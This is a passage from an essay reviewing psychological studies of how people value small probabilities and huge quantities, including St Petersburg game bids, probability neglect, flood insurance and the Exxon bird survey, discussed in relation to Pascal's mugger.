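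Doubts about whether the experimenters could pay explain very little of the low bids. A bid of $1.75 would equal the game's expected value only if the bidder believed that the experimenters could pay no more than $3. Hayden and Platt also offered imaginary games that stopped after a fixed number of flips. The expected value rose from $2.50 with three flips to $8.50 with fifteen, but the median bids were always $1.50 or $2.

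The diminishing value of money also explains the bids poorly. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, a person whose total wealth is $500 should pay about $5.50 for this version of the game, and a richer person should pay more. The rule also implies that people will bid more, relative to the prizes, when the prizes are tiny. But when Hayden and Platt varied the first prize from one cent to $4, the bids changed in proportion. Cramer's square-root rule fits that result because it gives the same ratio of bid to prize at any scale, but it values the game at $2.90. Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt ran an experiment that replaced money with minutes of waiting. People tend to take risks over delays, but they still put a low value on the game.

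Camerer combined a limit on the bank with loss aversion, the tendency to count losses more heavily than equal gains. If the bank can pay up to $1 billion and losses count double, a person should pay at most $17.55 when the prizes start at $2. Halving the prizes would lower that to roughly $9, still five times what the Duke students bid.

Hayden and Platt favour a simpler account, in which people bid roughly the median payoff. Half of all games end at $1 and another quarter at $2, so the median lies between those amounts. Of participants' 254 comments, 41% mentioned the chance of a particular result, such as breaking even. Only 3% mentioned diminishing value, and another 3% mentioned distrust or the limits of the bank.

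The median account also predicts that people will offer more per game when they can play many times, because a rare big prize becomes likely over a long series and raises the typical payoff per game. The mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 that the fair price per game grows with half the base-2 logarithm of the number of games, which gives about $5 a game for 1,000 games. In the eighteenth century, Buffon had hired a child to play the game 2,048 times and got an average payoff of 4.9 coins. Hayden and Platt's respondents offered more per game for 10 plays than for one, and still more for 100 and 1,000. People who valued each extra dollar less than the last, or who had doubts about the bank, should have offered less.

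People paid more for the rare prizes once they had a realistic chance of winning one. They therefore seem to refuse a single long shot more because they expect to lose than because they overlook rare events.

In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer instead interprets the low bids as a sign that people ignore improbable outcomes. "Moral impossibility" is an eighteenth-century term for a chance too small to matter. Neugebauer first had economics students bid their own money for a game in euros with the same prizes. The median bids were €1.50 when the largest prize was €250, €2.01 when it was €1,000, €2.00 when it was €10,000 and €1.85 when there was no limit. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Neugebauer calculated that the tests had about a one in three chance of missing a small real difference.

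Another 361 people, mostly students in a university canteen in Hannover, said what they would pay for games with lower prize limits. The expected values in this table assume that the game pays the limit whenever a run of tails would take the prize above it.

| Largest possible prize | Expected value | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | about €2.60 | €1 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 |
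| €50 | about €3.80 | €3 |
| €100 | about €4.30 | €3 |
| €1,000 | about €6.00 | €3 |

Offers rose with the limit until it reached €32, then levelled off. A strict median rule can't explain the rise, because the median payoff is the same in all six games. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore outcomes below some probability, but the paper variously gives this threshold as 1 in 64, 1 in 32 and 1 in 16.

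A cut-off that high can't be a general feature of how people treat probabilities. Many of the Colorado students paid well over the expected loss to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, and Tversky and Kahneman's students paid well over the expected winnings for a 1 in 100 chance of a prize. Something about the coin game must make its unlikely prizes easy to ignore, possibly how little they add to its expected value. Each extra flip adds only 50 cents, and raising the limit from €32 to €1,000 adds just €2.50. A participant can skip that calculation and lose almost nothing in expected value, which isn't true of an offer whose whole value lies in one remote outcome.

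People are reluctant to take some gambles even when the odds are not remote. Neugebauer describes an experiment in which James Cox and colleagues offered 30 people games limited to between one and nine coin flips, priced at 25 cents below their expected value. Participants had to use their own money, and most were unwilling to play, which Cox and colleagues attributed to risk aversion. The rarest outcome in any of these games had a chance of about 1 in 500, so the refusals are not evidence of how people respond to odds of one in a billion.

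### Learning the odds from experience

The coin game's players knew the exact odds. People who learn the odds by trial and error usually respond in the opposite way, giving rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, had 250 students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors on a screen. One door always gave 4 points. Another gave 40 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so the two were worth the same on average. The students exchanged points for money. Nobody told them the probabilities, but after each choice they saw what both doors would have paid. In the second half of the experiment, they chose the door with the rare large win 24.4% of the time.

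When the same doors took points away, the preference flipped, and 79.1% of the time students chose a 10% chance of losing 40 points over a sure loss of 4. In both cases they acted as though the rare outcome happened less often than it did.

Recalling only a few past results could produce this. Suppose a student recalls three past results from the risky door at random and picks whichever door looks better. There is about a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three was a win, in which case the student takes the sure 4 points. The other 27% of the time, the student recalls at least one win and picks the risky door. Mason and colleagues found that a sample of three fitted their data best, although a second group of students had stronger preferences than that sample size predicts.

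In that second group, the 40-point result was common and the rare result was zero. Offered a sure loss of 36 points or a 90% chance of losing 40, these students chose the gamble only 6.7% of the time. A rare good outcome therefore attracted more choices when it was the largest win on offer (24.4%) than when it was zero. Mason and colleagues suggest that people remember extreme results better. The stakes of a Pascalian offer are extreme, so this effect would favour accepting it, but in the experiment the effect was much weaker than the neglect of rare events.

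If each long-shot project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success, people will almost certainly never see one succeed. A donor who judges such projects by how earlier ones turned out therefore can't distinguish a 10⁻¹⁸ chance from no chance.

Many real decisions combine stated odds with experience, and Marchiori and Aharon point out that research on stated odds and research on experience make conflicting predictions about them. They ask whether people would insure against a rare natural disaster, at a price equal to the expected loss, if they knew the odds and also saw what happened each year. Models based on stated odds suggest that people would buy the insurance, while models based on experience suggest that they wouldn't.

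The Colorado students were in almost exactly this position, and neither prediction fits them well. All of them knew that the bag in these rounds held one red chip in a hundred. In the $40 experiment, no red chip appeared for 32 rounds, and the average bid fell from about five times the expected loss to about two, which looks like learning from experience. But after a red chip appeared in round 33, the share of students making substantial bids fell from about 80% to 67%, as if a second red chip had become less likely. In the $4 experiment, ten rounds at 1% passed without a loss, and the share of students bidding something rose from 60% to 80%. These students had already lost money at higher risks, and McClelland and colleagues think they came to feel that a red chip was due.

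### Flood insurance and lottery tickets

Insurance decisions outside the laboratory involve stakes large enough to matter. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) observe in *Ignoring Disaster* that people frequently go without insurance against unlikely large losses, even when the terms are very favourable. McClelland and colleagues note that many people refuse to insure against floods or earthquakes, while many seem to place very high values on avoiding hazardous waste that poses a similar or smaller risk.

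It is hard to tell from insurance sales why homeowners go without flood insurance. They may have rounded the risk of a flood to zero, but they may also be unable to afford the premium, expect the government to help after a flood, or think their own house is safe. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show that even people who maximise expected utility could go uninsured, because finding out the true probability takes time and effort. A household that suspects the risk is tiny may not think it worth looking into, and in sales data it looks the same as a household that ignores small risks on principle.

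Neighbours can also hold very different beliefs about the same hazard. McClelland and colleagues surveyed people living near a landfill in Monterey Park, California, where monitoring had found no significant danger. One group of residents rated the health risk about as low as that of consuming saccharin, while another rated it close to that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. House prices fell further in neighbourhoods where more people rated the risk as high. Residents with such different beliefs could respond very differently even if they all weighed probabilities perfectly. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rare disasters, likewise describes people as either overestimating how often such events happen or dismissing them entirely.

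Changing how officials state a risk may help to distinguish what people believe about it from their neglect of it. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that quoting the chance of a flood over many years, rather than one, could lead more people to buy insurance. A 1% yearly risk becomes a 26% risk over 30 years. In the Colorado auction, however, quoting the risk over 25 rounds lowered bids. The two are compatible if the students start out willing to pay more than the expected loss, uninsured homeowners start out willing to pay less, and the longer period moves both groups closer to it.

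Unlike uninsured homeowners, lottery players are not deterred by a tiny probability in itself, and they pay for a remote chance even though the average ticket returns less than it costs. Cao and Scheibehenne put worldwide spending on lottery tickets at about $250 billion a year, or roughly $30 for every person alive. The odds of winning a large jackpot can be worse than one in a hundred million, far longer than any in the laboratory experiments.

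Lottery sales alone don't show how many people respond this way. Marchiori and Aharon note that only a small share of the population plays regularly, so total sales reflect the tastes of people who like lotteries. Players also lose nearly every draw, which could drive away those who learn from experience and leave those who don't. Many countries require lotteries to publish the odds, but sales figures don't show what chance buyers think they have of winning.

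A lottery ticket costs a few dollars, the prize goes to the buyer, and the operator has a record of paying. In Long-Shot Utopia, an entire donation goes to research, the benefits go to other people, and nobody can check the odds. A person could buy a ticket every week and refuse to fund the research without being inconsistent.

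## Studies in which people disregard the odds of frightening, hopeful or harmful outcomes

Insurance bids and lottery tickets involve paying money for a chance of receiving money, so people can multiply the prize by the odds. Pascalian offers usually concern things without a price, such as death, pain or an eternity of happiness. When such an outcome frightens or excites people, the amount they will pay often hardly changes with its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) named this habit in *Probability Neglect*. Probability neglect is the best psychological reason to expect people to accept some Pascalian offers, although some of the evidence for it is weak.

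### Electric shocks, holidays and a kiss

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared outcomes that stir emotion with plainer ones of similar value. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Each said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants priced a chance of a $500 discount, either on tuition fees or on a trip to Europe. The table gives the median prices.

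| Outcome | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| $500 off tuition fees | $5 | $478 |
| $500 off a trip to Europe | $20 | $450 |

People would pay $19.86 to avoid a shock that was certain, so they found it about as bad as losing $20. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock, which was seven times what they would pay to avoid the same chance of losing $20. When the chance was 99%, they would pay little more than half as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. Since $7 is about 35% of $19.86, they treated a 1% chance of a shock almost like a 35% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, fitted to gambles for money, gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of only 5.5%.

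Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that, contrary to what prospect theory assumes, the weight of a probability depends on what is at stake, because people react to the thought of the outcome. The thought of a shock is about as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%, so most of the reaction appears as soon as the shock becomes possible.

In their best-known demonstration, 70% of students preferred $50 in cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when both prizes were certain. When each prize had only a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss. But this experiment had just 40 participants. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated it with about 7,000 people and did not find the reversal. In their study, the kiss was slightly less popular when the prizes were unlikely than when they were certain.

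The result for shocks has held up better. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked 70 Harvard law students how much they would demand to accept a shock, either right after class or a year later. Students who demanded less than a price the experimenters had set would take part and be paid that price, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The median demand for a 1% chance of a shock was $50 for either date. For a certain shock, it was $50 for the same day and $100 for a year later. The average demands were about twice as high for a certain shock, but a few enormous demands inflated them, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some of the $50 may also have been for taking part in such an odd experiment at all, which wouldn't depend on the odds of a shock.

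Emotion may not be the whole explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that people can easily take 1% of $20 but have no number to multiply when the outcome is a shock or an object. They found that people pay less attention to the odds of winning ordinary goods than to the odds of winning money. If they are right, responses to a Pascalian offer should depend partly on whether its two sides are measured in the same unit. Yudkowsky's mugger asks for five dollars to spare an enormous number of lives, so the victim has to compare money with lives. Long-Shot Utopia sets a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10²⁷ lives against a sure 1,000 lives, which makes the multiplication much easier.

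### A cancer risk in plain and vivid words

Sunstein's own experiment varied how the same outcome was described. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student read about a risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Half read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Sunstein and Zeckhauser later repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard.

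| | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, risk of 1 in a million | $71 | $133 | $59 | $212 |
| Average price, risk of 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |
| Increase for a tenfold risk | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | 4.1 times | 1.2 times |

In Chicago, the gap between the plain and vivid versions could easily have been due to chance. At Harvard it was statistically significant, although each group had only 13 to 20 students. The Harvard students who read the vivid description said they would pay almost as much to remove the smaller risk as the larger one. If a million people each paid $212 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, they would spend $212 million to prevent one expected case of cancer. For the larger risk, the students' answers work out to $25 million per case.

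The answer sheet may have exaggerated the effect. Students chose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and "$800 or more", so someone who valued removing the smaller risk at $200 could not have recorded a price ten times as high for the larger one. The vivid description raised prices for the smaller risk, which left fewer higher options for the larger one.

Sunstein argues that probability neglect occurs because intense emotion draws people's attention to the worst case and away from how likely it is. He distinguishes this from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Someone who has just seen a plane crash on the news may overestimate the chance of another, whereas someone showing probability neglect may refuse to fly despite knowing that the chance is tiny. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

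Studies of bodily reactions fit his account. When experimenters told people that they might receive a shock after a countdown, the shock's stated intensity affected their arousal, but its probability did not. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the dread people feel while deciding from the emotions they expect to feel later. People can discount expected misery by its probability, but they already feel the dread, which can be strong even when the probability is low.

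Choices don't always follow these feelings. In another study that Sunstein describes, the prices people set for risky investments reflected the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly did. Insurance seems to be different. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports that when the odds were vague, worry predicted what people would pay much better than their own probability estimates did, and that a thousandfold increase in the risk had almost no effect on the amount.

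The source of a danger can also matter more than its size. In experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people reacted the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million from nuclear waste, but they did distinguish between larger and smaller risks from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Switching from radon to nuclear waste changed people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk. When people were given comparisons with everyday risks, the switch still had the effect of about a 2,000-fold increase.

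Naming a harm can have a similar effect. Surgical patients in Singapore perceived a greater risk when a survey named a complication of anaesthesia than when it linked the same probability to an everyday event, according to *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making among patients*. In an American experiment, people offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause. No belief about the odds can justify offering more for the narrower policy, because the broader one pays out whenever the narrower one does.

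People can react strongly to a rare event without neglecting its probability. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 1,700 Americans and students what self-driving cars must get right before people adopt them. Respondents considered the choice between killing a passenger and killing a pedestrian more important than technical faults and legal liability, although critics call such dilemmas incredibly rare. A buyer can reasonably want to know whether a car would sacrifice its owner, even if the car would rarely face that choice.

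### Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million

People also have trouble with small probabilities even when they are not very frightened, because the numbers mean little to them on their own. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge how safe it was. Sunstein reports that people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average premium was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

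Each person saw only one of these risks. Almost everyone knows that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 10 million, but someone who sees either figure alone may just think "small". Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, meaning that people can't tell whether a number is high or low without something to compare it with.

People often give too little weight to the difference between two risks, even when they see them side by side. In one British survey, over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount for safety despite a large difference in the risk. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

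Kunreuther and colleagues did make people more sensitive to the odds by comparing the plant's risk with others, such as the risk of dying in a car accident. People needed fairly detailed scenarios at different points on the probability scale, rather than a bare comparison, so that they could draw on their own sense of how dangerous each one was. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* likewise reports that comparisons seemed to help people assess the lowest risks.

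No everyday danger has odds comparable to those in Long-Shot Utopia. A 10⁻¹⁸ chance is the chance that three independent one-in-a-million events all happen, and nobody has a feel for that. Donors who read only the number would probably respond in much the same way to 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁴. The experiments don't show whether they would give nothing or give generously, because a constant average premium could come from many people paying a moderate amount or from some bidding nothing and others bidding high.

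### Harms that people leave out

Some people respond to a small chance of harm as if there were no risk, rather than reacting to the worst case. Gurmankin Levy and Baron (2005), in *How Bad Is a 10% Chance of Losing a Toe?*, asked doctors and laypeople to judge how bad it would be to face various chances of medical harm. Wilkinson cites the study as finding that many respondents rated a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than no risk.

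Taken literally, this is rounding to zero, but ratings measure such small differences poorly. If a harm that is sure to happen rates 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, a 1% chance of it should rate 0.4, and a careful respondent might well write down zero. The same person could still pay something to avoid the risk.

Sunstein mentions that when researchers told people the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1%. Sunstein calls both this reaction and panic over tiny risks "probability neglect", because in each case people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" without asking how likely they are. However, only people who feel unsafe would pay Pascal's mugger.

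Wilkinson also cites *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, 2018), which is harder to classify. In this study, adults eligible for jury service judged a hypothetical robbery case. Changing the chance of a false match from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million made little difference to how often they convicted.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the other evidence. If the other evidence makes guilt and innocence equally likely, a match with a 1 in 100 error rate raises the probability of guilt to about 99%, and a match with a 1 in a million error rate raises it to 99.9999%. A sensible juror could convict in both cases. But if the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at only 1 to 1,000, the two matches raise the probability to about 9% and 99.9%, and a juror who convicts on the weaker match will convict people who are probably innocent. The verdicts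 alone therefore don't show that jurors misunderstood the error rate.

### Watching which odds people read

Most of these studies infer neglect from prices or ratings. Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, observed it more directly. They hid information about eight COVID-19 vaccines behind boxes on a screen. The 1,200 American participants could uncover each side effect, benefit and probability by moving the mouse over its box, and then said whether they would accept each vaccine. A decision counted as probability neglect if the participant looked at an outcome but not its probability.

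Participants who opposed COVID-19 vaccination neglected the probability of a side effect in 15% of their decisions, compared with 13% for neutral participants and 9% for supporters, but further checks did not confirm the differences between the groups. In each group, between 31% and 47% of participants neglected this probability at least once. Participants less often neglected the probability that a vaccine would protect them, doing so in 8% of decisions among opponents, 6% among neutral participants and 4% among supporters.

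These percentages are low for a habit that supposedly dominates reactions to frightening outcomes. In most decisions, people either looked up the odds of every side effect they read about or looked at no side effects at all. Opponents opened none of the boxes in 18% of their decisions. But Fuławka and colleagues' model of the choices suggests that opponents often disregarded odds they had read, so counting unopened boxes probably understates how often people disregarded the odds.

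Participants who read about an extreme side effect but not its probability were much more likely to refuse the vaccine, while those who did the same with a mild side effect were much more likely to accept it. The extreme side effects included blood clots, which AstraZeneca's vaccine caused in 20 people per million, and the mild ones included tiredness, which Sinovac's caused in 82,000 per million.

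Fear can't be the only explanation for a pattern that runs in both directions, and a simple guess would produce it too. Suppose someone who skips the odds assumes that any side effect happens to about 1 person in 1,000. That guess is 50 times too high for the blood clots and 82 times too low for the tiredness, so this person will be too quick to refuse the first vaccine and to accept the second, even while weighing the assumed probability correctly. The study also can't show that skipping the odds caused the refusals, because people who had already decided to refuse had little reason to keep reading.

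### Acting on a chance that people reject

Sometimes people act as if an outcome were possible even though they say it isn't. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) offered students two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls to the experimenter after death. The paper included a note that it was not a legal or binding contract, and the students could tear it up as soon as they had signed. Fewer than a quarter signed without further persuasion, and those who refused had trouble explaining why.

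Much like Pascal's wager, the contract sets a tiny sure gain against a remote chance of eternal loss. If a student valued a soul at just $10 million, any chance above 1 in 5 million that the contract worked would make two dollars too low a price. Anyone who values a soul infinitely should refuse if there is any chance at all that the contract works. The students who refused therefore did what Pascal would have advised, whether or not they reasoned as he did.

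The students may have had other motives for refusing. Signing can feel disrespectful to one's family or religion, and a student may suspect the experimenter wants to make fun of people who agree. Refusing also cost them only two dollars. The experiment would be better evidence about small probabilities if the students had also refused $1,000.

Paul Rozin and colleagues removed most of these complications in a 1986 experiment. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then put a label reading "sodium cyanide" on whichever bottle they chose. Afterwards they were less willing to drink sugar water made with sugar from that bottle, even though they knew it held no poison.

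Jane Risen's *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016) explains how such reactions persist. Risen argues that people can recognise an intuition as irrational and still go along with it, which she calls acquiescence. Psychologists often assume that people who notice a mistaken intuition will correct it, but she argues that noticing and correcting are separate steps. For example, many people are reluctant to swap one lottery ticket for another, although every ticket has the same chance of winning. Risen and Thomas Gilovich found that people feel a ticket they have given away is more likely to win, apparently because they can easily imagine the regret.

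Risen and Gilovich also studied the feeling that it is dangerous to tempt fate. Students thought a teacher was more likely to call on them if they had not done the reading, even though the teacher couldn't know. Klein and colleagues repeated this study too and found a smaller effect. Imagining a bad outcome had made it seem more likely, which Sunstein would attribute to availability rather than to neglect of the odds.

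If people can act on a chance they consider nonexistent, convincing them that a threat is almost certainly empty may not stop them from paying, and someone who pays a mugger may not have assigned any probability to the mugger's story.

### Which offers people might accept

Threats seem the most likely to succeed. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists understand this and cause fear far out of proportion to the expected harm. Reassurance may not help much, since discussing a remote danger tends to increase people's concern even when the discussion is mostly credible assurances that the risk is minute. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people received two estimates of a risk, one from industry and one from government, and gave more weight to the higher one regardless of its source.

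Yudkowsky's mugger nevertheless makes a poor threat by these standards. His victims are unimaginably many strangers in a simulation, and his magic powers seem funny before they seem frightening. A threat to the listener's own child, from someone who could conceivably carry it out, would be more effective even though it involves only one life. Chain letters that promise bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain have the right form, because the harm is personal and complying takes almost no effort.

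Promises can work the same way if people can picture the prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants would pay $20, four times the expected value, for a 1% chance of a $500 discount on a trip to Europe, but only $5 for the same chance of a $500 discount on tuition. Lottery advertising also relies on people imagining the prize. The 1,000 quadrillion happy days that Bostrom's mugger offers are much harder to imagine.

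Long-Shot Utopia has even less in it to stir emotion, because its 10²⁷ beneficiaries don't exist yet and the research might produce any kind of happy life. Malaria is easier to picture, so any emotional pull probably favours the charity that is sure to save 1,000 lives. A fundraiser who presented the same research as the only protection against a horrifying plague would probably raise more money, even with the same odds and number of lives.

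Sunstein expects people to think about probabilities once they can see the downsides of ignoring them. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than other travellers to accept delays and charges for airport security. Someone who gives a mugger five dollars to be rid of a disturbing thought may therefore start to consider the odds if the mugger demands their savings. A fanatic would hand over the savings too if the threatened harm were large enough.

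## Studies of insensitivity to the size of what is at stake

Pascal's mugger gains nothing by threatening more victims if his listener reacts to every huge number in the same way. The best-known evidence that people react this way comes from a survey about birds that an oil company paid for.

### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such losses by asking people what they would pay to prevent them, a method called contingent valuation. Exxon hired a team of economists to test how accurate the method was.

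*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia about waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds but make oil products more expensive. Each shopper read one of three figures for the number of birds at risk, then wrote down the most their household would pay each year for the nets.

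| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as described | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 |

The average offer rose by 10% when a hundred times as many birds were at stake, and that increase could easily have been due to chance. The offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test. The results of a companion survey were even worse. People offered an average of $144 to limit the damage from small oil spills and $95 to limit the damage from all spills, including small ones.

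The averages exclude 29% of the bird respondents, mainly people who gave no figure, objected to paying or named very large sums. A more serious problem is that many people in the early focus groups had estimated what the policy would cost rather than what it was worth to them. The economists reworded the question to discourage this. But a net costs the same however many birds would have landed in the pond, so anyone who still thought about cost had a good reason to ignore the number of birds. The percentages may also have hidden the difference, since "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" sound nearly alike.

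In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson, a defender of such surveys, reanalysed the data without the most extreme offers. He found that people would pay about $8.50 more for each additional percentage point of the birds that the nets would save. The offer rose from roughly $48 for the fewest birds to $64 for the most, a third more money for a hundred times as many birds. Even Carson thinks the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall as evidence at all.

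David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122. Carson points out that two very large offers distort these averages, and that without them the averages rise steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. So people probably do offer more for more birds, but their offers rise far less than the number of birds does.

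### Saving 4,500 people from a small camp or a large one

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested whether people take numbers more seriously when the victims are human. They ran three experiments with students. In the first, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees, and each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a roads programme and a jobs programme, but never with the other water programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, the programme for the small camp scored 0.45 against these alternatives and the one for the large camp scored −0.20.

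In the second experiment, students decided whether to send a plane whose equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time. (Some of them had misunderstood the question. Only 60% realised that the plane would save about the same number of people in either place.)

This experiment also varied the odds. The equipment was certain to work in half of the cases and had a 60% chance of working in the other half. The lower odds cut the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but the average rating of the plane's benefit fell only from 5.67 to 5.33 on a scale from 0 to 8. The size of the camp, which made no difference to the number of lives saved, affected the ratings far more than the odds did.

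The third experiment asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About two-thirds of the 165 students required more lives saved when the disease killed more people, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. By those standards, a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the least deadly disease would get the money, but one that saved 50,000 from the deadliest would not. Another 28% gave the same answer for all three diseases, and their median was 100 lives.

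The refugee result has not replicated well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021). FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite effect. The original sample of 54 students was weak evidence, and people's judgments don't reliably favour the smaller camp.

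### Why the quantity drops out

On one account, people who read about the ponds picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that matches how the picture makes them feel. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the number barely affects the offer. Facing History and Ourselves' *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, a reading about indifference to mass killing, makes the related point that images hold people's emotions longer than numbers do. If this account is right, a donor feels about as much for the 10²⁷ happy lives in Long-Shot Utopia as for whichever one life they imagine.

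Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued instead that people are buying moral satisfaction. Economists call this a "warm glow", which Bishop (2018) describes as the benefit a person gets from personally donating towards a public good. Saving 2,000 birds may provide all the glow a shopper wants. Carson objects that the original theory was about voluntary gifts and doesn't predict a glow from paying taxes anonymously. The shoppers would have paid for the nets through higher petrol prices, which seem even less likely to make anyone feel generous.

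Others may be thinking in proportions. The water programme saves 41% of the people in the small camp but under 2% of those in the large one, so its effect in the large camp can seem negligible. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues favour this explanation, and compare it with the way a fixed drop in brightness seems greater when the light is already dim. The explanation also fits the bird survey fairly well, because even the largest number of birds was only about 2% of the total. Its implications for Long-Shot Utopia are much less clear, because the donor has no obvious total to compare 10²⁷ lives with.

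Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments to test several of these ideas. The results generally counted against warm glow, against the idea that people treat the question as a request for a contribution, and against the idea that they have a fixed budget for each kind of good. Baron and Greene think the kind of good is more prominent than its quantity, so people ask themselves how important it is to save birds, and the answer doesn't depend on how many birds there are. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, finds the same reliance on importance in many other judgments of value.

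On this explanation, a donor who judges by the kind of good will find both options in Long-Shot Utopia equally important, because both are about human lives. The donor will then choose by the odds, which are a billion billion times better for the charity. The same donor might well accept a long shot at saving lives if the alternative were something seemingly trivial, such as five dollars.

### Where people put a million

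People may also have little idea how large the numbers are. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin asked American adults to mark where various numbers belong on a line from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs about a thousandth of the way along. About half of the participants placed the numbers roughly correctly, but nearly all the others put a million close to the middle.

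They spaced the numbers evenly within each half of the line, so they weren't guessing at random. They seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps, like one, two and three. These participants were also more optimistic than the others about political strategies that would barely reduce the problem they were meant to solve.

The names of larger numbers continue the same list. 10²⁷ is an octillion, and a million times that is a decillion, only two words further on. If a thousand is the first word in the list, an octillion is the ninth and a decillion the eleventh, so someone who goes by the words would think of the second number as about a fifth larger. Most people don't know these words in order, and for them the two numbers may not differ at all. (Written as powers of ten, the numbers look just as close, 27 against 33.)

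Still, misplacing a number on a line is a different error from misvaluing lives, and it can't be the main explanation for the bird survey's results, because most adults know how much larger 200,000 is than 2,000.

### Surveys that do find sensitivity

Carson argues that good survey design can generally avoid the problem. Critics of contingent valuation had written that only a handful of studies had tested whether separate groups offer more for more of the same good, but Carson counted over 30 such tests. He also found some of the critics' evidence weaker than it looked. Kahneman had reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50%. In another study that critics cite, people offered an average of $29 to protect one American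 wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which together had about ten times as much land.

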